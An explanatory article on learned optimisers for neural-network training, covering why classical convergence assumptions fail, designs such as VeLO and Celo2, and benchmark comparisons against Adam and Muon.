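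The test was a control problem with two state variables, planning 20 moves ahead with a limit on the size of each control input. After training on 100-step runs, the learned solver made faster early progress than projected gradient descent, and both came close to the solution by step 100. The learned solver had learned to push inputs to their limits immediately when necessary. When the controller had time for only a few solver steps per move, the learned solver also significantly reduced the total cost over 30 moves.

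The guarantee is weak over such short runs. With a step size of about 0.000038, the proven rate for this problem reduces the distance to the solution by less than 1% in 100 steps. The limit on the size of the learned correction shrinks just as slowly, so the correction can be almost as large at step 100 as at the start. The decay condition rules out divergence in much longer runs, but the evidence for the early speed comes from the experiment.

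## Learned optimisers for training neural networks

Training a neural network is an optimisation problem, so a learned optimiser could do the job that Adam usually does. The network being trained is called the target, and fitting the optimiser's own weights is called meta-training. A general-purpose optimiser has to work on any target the user chooses, so most of the assumptions behind the earlier theorems fail.

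### Which assumptions fail

Suppose a target has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. If it should return the input unchanged, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimiser, where the largest curvature is a² + b². Gradient descent needs a step size below 1 near (1, 1), but below 0.02 near (10, 0.1). The set of minimisers is unbounded, so no single β bounds the curvature at all of them.

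Convexity and the PL inequality both fail in the same example. Half the squared gradient norm equals (a² + b²) times the loss, so the PL constant shrinks to zero as the weights do. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. If the loss were convex, it would also be minimal at (0, 0), because that point lies halfway between the minimisers (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Training on mini-batches also makes the gradients noisy. With step size 1/β, the smoothness inequality guarantees an average decrease in the loss of ‖g‖²/(2β) without noise, but only (‖g‖² − σ²)/(2β) with noise of variance σ². It therefore guarantees no decrease when σ² ≥ ‖g‖².

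A learned step size makes this worse because it depends on the noisy gradient. Suppose the gradient is 5 on a fifth of the batches and −0.5 on the rest, so the average is 0.6 and the weight should decrease. A network that outputs p = 0.1 for the first value and p = 1 for the second stays within the cap of 2. But it moves the weight down by 0.5/β a fifth of the time and up by 0.5/β the rest of the time, so the weight increases on average.

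Statistical guarantees fail because users keep inventing new architectures, so the networks they train do not come from the meta-training distribution. Large networks also take too much compute for anyone to run a thousand held-out tests.

Finally, real runs are often far longer than those in meta-training, which gives slowly growing errors time to become large.

### A small network for every weight

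In *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Kordík (2025) explain that a general recurrent network is almost impossible to use as an optimiser once the network being trained has several thousand weights. Designers therefore apply one small network to each weight separately, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did in 2016, so the same optimiser works on networks of any size.

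A widely used version, small_fc_lopt, has a simple network with no memory of its own. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, list its main inputs: the weight, its gradient, running averages of the gradient and its square, and averages of the squared gradient over the weight's row and column. The optimiser divides each input by its root mean square over the whole weight matrix. The network then outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by

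−λ₁ d exp(λ₂m).

Huang and colleagues give 0.001 as the usual value of both constants. The exponential then stays close to 1 unless m is in the hundreds, so a typical step is about 0.001d.

Unlike the capped update, this formula does not multiply the output by the gradient, so the weights can keep moving after reaching a minimum. Dividing by the root mean square also removes the gradient's overall scale, so the gradient input stays almost the same if every gradient in the matrix becomes a thousand times smaller.

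VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest learned optimiser, adds a second level by giving each weight matrix an LSTM with 512 units. The LSTM reads summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed, and generates the weights of the small per-weight network, which has two hidden layers of four units. This lets VeLO learn its own step-size schedule, but the user must specify the length of the run in advance.

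Celo2 (2026) uses a small network to supply only a direction for each weight. The optimiser then orthogonalises each matrix's update, which makes the update's singular values roughly equal, and rescales it to a fixed size. Apart from weight decay, the user's learning rate therefore determines how far the weights move. This prevents sudden jumps, but the weights stop moving only because the schedule reduces the learning rate to zero, whether or not they are near a minimum.

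*Celo* (2025) describes meta-training as a two-level problem in which the inner level trains the target and the outer level adjusts the optimiser. VeLO and Celo2 use evolution strategies for the outer level.

The two were trained at very different scales. Metz and colleagues generated a huge variety of tasks by sampling model types, datasets and loss functions, and used about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips). Celo2 was trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, each of which involved classifying 8 × 8 images with a tiny network. Its designers added variety by randomly rescaling the target's weights. On a language model with 30 million weights, *Celo2* reports a validation loss of 3.81 with this rescaling and 4.42 without it.

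### VeLO and the independent test

Metz and colleagues first tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to those in meta-training. They ran it for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, and more than four times faster on about half. It also beat 14 other hand-designed optimisers with tuned learning rates, including Shampoo, on every task. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, did better when they tried 1,000 settings per task, but a single run of VeLO still beat it on more than 85% of tasks.

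VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group.

Metz and colleagues also reported where VeLO failed:

- **Model size.** VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor run with a quarter of the batch size.
- **Run length.** Meta-training included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended with a worse loss than shorter ones.
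- **Continuing a finished run.** In a test on 620 tasks, simply letting VeLO run past its planned end was the worst of the options in 52% of cases.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In one simulated walking task, the robot learned only to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings on four MLCommons workloads. They scored each optimiser on how long it took to reach a target, with a score of 1 meaning it was the fastest on every workload.

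| Optimiser | Speed on training targets | Speed on validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO, told the full run length | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the run length | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while each version of VeLO reached only one. VeLO did best on the validation targets, although its designers had trained it to minimise training loss. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several workloads were prone to overfitting, so fitting the training data less well may have helped VeLO.

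They also dispute the claim that VeLO has nothing to tune. When they gave VeLO the full run length as input, it reached the training target on a molecular dataset but missed the one on advertising data. When they entered 75% of that length instead, the results were reversed.

Rezk and colleagues set the targets from results at 75% of the time budget, which puts VeLO at a disadvantage when it is configured for the full run. The Adam variants finished their learning-rate schedules at about that point, whereas VeLO's loss drops sharply just before its planned end. The version configured for the shorter run avoids this problem, but its training score was no better.

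The two studies also differ in how closely the test tasks resembled meta-training. If the 83 tasks had been drawn at random from the tasks users care about, VeLO's wins on all of them would put its rate of losing to tuned Adam below 3.5% at 95% confidence, by the held-out bound. On the MLCommons workloads, VeLO missed three training targets that untuned Adam reached. Four workloads are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the two studies measured speed differently, but the contrast suggests that success on familiar tasks did not reliably predict success on unfamiliar ones.

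### Cheaper optimisers and longer runs

Later work has tried to make optimisers transfer to larger targets without using as much compute for meta-training as VeLO. Thérien and colleagues' μLO (2024) uses maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width. A unit in a layer of width d adds up d products. If a training step shifts all d weights by δ in a consistent direction, the sum changes in proportion to dδ, so doubling the width doubles the effect. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes dividing the learning rate by d in hidden layers to correct for this, so that a setting found on a narrow network also suits a wide one. The theory behind μP concerns very wide networks and the relative size of their updates, and it does not guarantee that training converges.

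Celo reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but did not transfer to large targets. *Celo2* attributes this to the step-size schedule, which Celo learned along with the update rule. The Celo2 optimiser, which leaves the schedule to the user, beat tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its meta-training targets. It also won on an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. The comparison used seven learning rates for each optimiser except VeLO, which sets its own.

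Muon is a stronger baseline. It orthogonalises a running average of gradients, and one version of Celo2 orthogonalises the small network's output instead but is otherwise identical. On a language model with 124 million weights, that version finished with a validation loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3679 for the default Celo2. Its advantage of 0.0005 over Muon is too small to show that the learned rule is better. Celo2 also stores about five numbers per weight, counting the weight itself, while Adam stores three. Orthogonalisation makes Celo2's runs about 1.3 times as long as Adam's, although the ratio depends on the task.

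Huang and colleagues improved on this with a method that spends more of meta-training on the later parts of long runs. Their version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

They ran experiments on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, with three random seeds. They tuned the amount of data augmentation separately and found that learned optimisers needed more of it than AdamW.

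| Optimiser | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc_lopt | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc_lopt with longer meta-training runs | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with longer meta-training runs | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Changing only the meta-training of small_fc_lopt more than doubled its accuracy on the second model. No convergence theorem accounts for this improvement.

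*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) presents an optimiser that is closer to classical momentum. It stores averages of the gradient over separate periods of the run, and a network outputs a non-negative coefficient for each average. Up to 256 weights share each coefficient. The update is the negative of the weighted sum, so it is always a combination of past gradients, but the method does not cap its size based on the curvature.

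Choi and colleagues tested several learned optimisers on 12 small language, image and graph tasks. They measured the average gain over Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no schedule:

| Optimiser | Gain over fixed Adam |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimiser | 5.3% |
| VeLO | 4.5% |
| SGD with momentum, tuned for each task | 3.7% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 2.9% |
| μLO | 0.4% |
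| Celo2 | −6.0% |

The top result depends partly on Adam, which trained the input and output layers of the language models. μLO's average combines widely varying results. It nearly matched the best optimiser on the nine graph tasks, but on an image transformer it reached 20% accuracy, compared with 25% for fixed Adam. Celo2 may have scored poorly because Choi and colleagues used its recommended configuration, while the successful tests in *Celo2* searched for a learning rate on each task.

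| Optimiser | Longest meta-training run | Longest or largest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 200,000 steps | More than 200,000 steps; 8 billion weights | Fell behind hand-designed optimisers in both |
| Celo2 | 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps; 1.3 billion weights | Beat tuned AdamW in both |
| Choi and colleagues' optimiser | 160 steps | 250,000 steps; 110 million weights | Beat fixed Adam on one long run and tied on another; tied on the largest model |

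The last tie is weak evidence of transfer, because probably neither optimiser trained the larger model properly. Both finished training BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, at a loss of 7.41, while the learned optimiser reached about 3.4 on the far smaller BERT-Tiny.

### Two hundred handwritten digits

In the earlier test on 200 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Song and colleagues used their capped solver to train a convolutional classifier with about 1,500 weights. A solver trained for 200 epochs reached a lower loss in 100 steps than gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reached in 10,000. Another solver, trained for 100 epochs, reached almost exactly the same loss in 100 steps as gradient descent did in 10,000.

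The test shows that the design can work on a non-convex objective with no known β, which the theorem does not cover. Song and colleagues say they limited the theory to the squared loss partly because it gives an explicit rate.

The apparent hundredfold saving does not count the steps used to train the solver. Song and colleagues present the test as a comparison of training convergence and describe a single set of 200 digits. If they trained the solver on those digits, with one run of 100 steps per epoch, then 100 epochs took 10,000 steps, the same number that gradient descent used to reach the same loss. The solver would save work only when someone reused it, and the test does not include a second target.

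A larger learning rate might also have closed much of the gap. Once a classifier labels every training digit correctly, its loss can keep falling just because its weights grow. In the simplest model, the loss is e⁻ʷ, and gradient descent with learning rate η reduces it to about 1/(ηt) after t steps. A learning rate of 1 would then reach the same loss in a hundredth of the steps needed at 0.01. The real classifier might be unstable at 1, but comparing against a tuned learning rate or Adam would have been fairer. A tiny loss on 200 training digits is also no evidence of accuracy on new ones.

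### Would a guarantee make a difference?

One view is that convergence guarantees are beside the point here, because Adam has no useful one either. Janson and colleagues note that theory guarantees neither a global optimum nor the best possible rate when training modern networks, and people train them anyway. Janson and colleagues write that VeLO is "seldom used", and they list four barriers:

- existing software concentrates on meta-training;
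- the best learned optimisers had no version for PyTorch, the most popular framework;
- users had no good way to share trained optimisers;
- each step took too long.

Janson and colleagues do not list missing guarantees among the barriers. They were introducing a software library, so they had reason to look for barriers that software could remove. But the last barrier on their list was certainly real. Their faster code raised VeLO's throughput from 50 to 191 images per second on an image transformer with a batch size of 32.

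Muon's history also supports this view, since good results were enough to win users over. It appeared in 2024 and became known through public competitions to train networks quickly. By 2025 there was a version for large language models, and Muon is now a standard baseline for learned optimisers.

The opposing view is that learned optimisers are rarely used partly because they lack guarantees. Sobotka and colleagues write that problems with stability and generalisation still limit the practical use of these optimisers. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) adds that the optimisers' internal states are opaque, and that they may generalise poorly without an explicit check on the reliability of the gradient signal.

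A difference between Adam and learned optimisers supports this view. Noisy gradients and unknown curvature affect both, but a learned optimiser can also fail because the target task is unlike its meta-training tasks or because the run is longer than its meta-training horizon. VeLO has failed in both ways, on large models and on long runs. Such failures can appear late in an expensive run, and the user has few remedies. If Adam diverges, users usually lower the learning rate, but when VeLO diverged on a language model with 100 million weights, Metz and colleagues had to trace the problem to growing activations before they could fix it with weight decay.

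A theorem that the gradient eventually tends to zero would not have helped with the 8-billion-weight model, though, because an optimiser can satisfy it and still be far slower than Adafactor. A limit on how much worse than Adam a run can be, at any model size or run length, would be more useful. A safeguard that compares losses during the run comes closest to this, but mini-batch noise makes the comparison less reliable.

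Cost, software and uneven results explain much of the limited use of learned optimisers. On present evidence, the lack of a convergence theorem does not seem to be what holds them back, since people use Adam and Muon without one. The case for some assurance about how learned optimisers behave on unfamiliar targets is stronger, because the documented failures occurred there.

If PyLO and similar libraries brought learned optimisers into common use without any new guarantee, that would support the first view. Rapid adoption after repeated wins over tuned Muon on models with several billion weights would also support it. If learned optimisers achieved those wins but engineers still avoided them for fear of a failed run, that would support the second view. A more direct test would offer users the same optimiser with and without a safeguard, matched for average speed, and record which version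 they chose for their most expensive runs.
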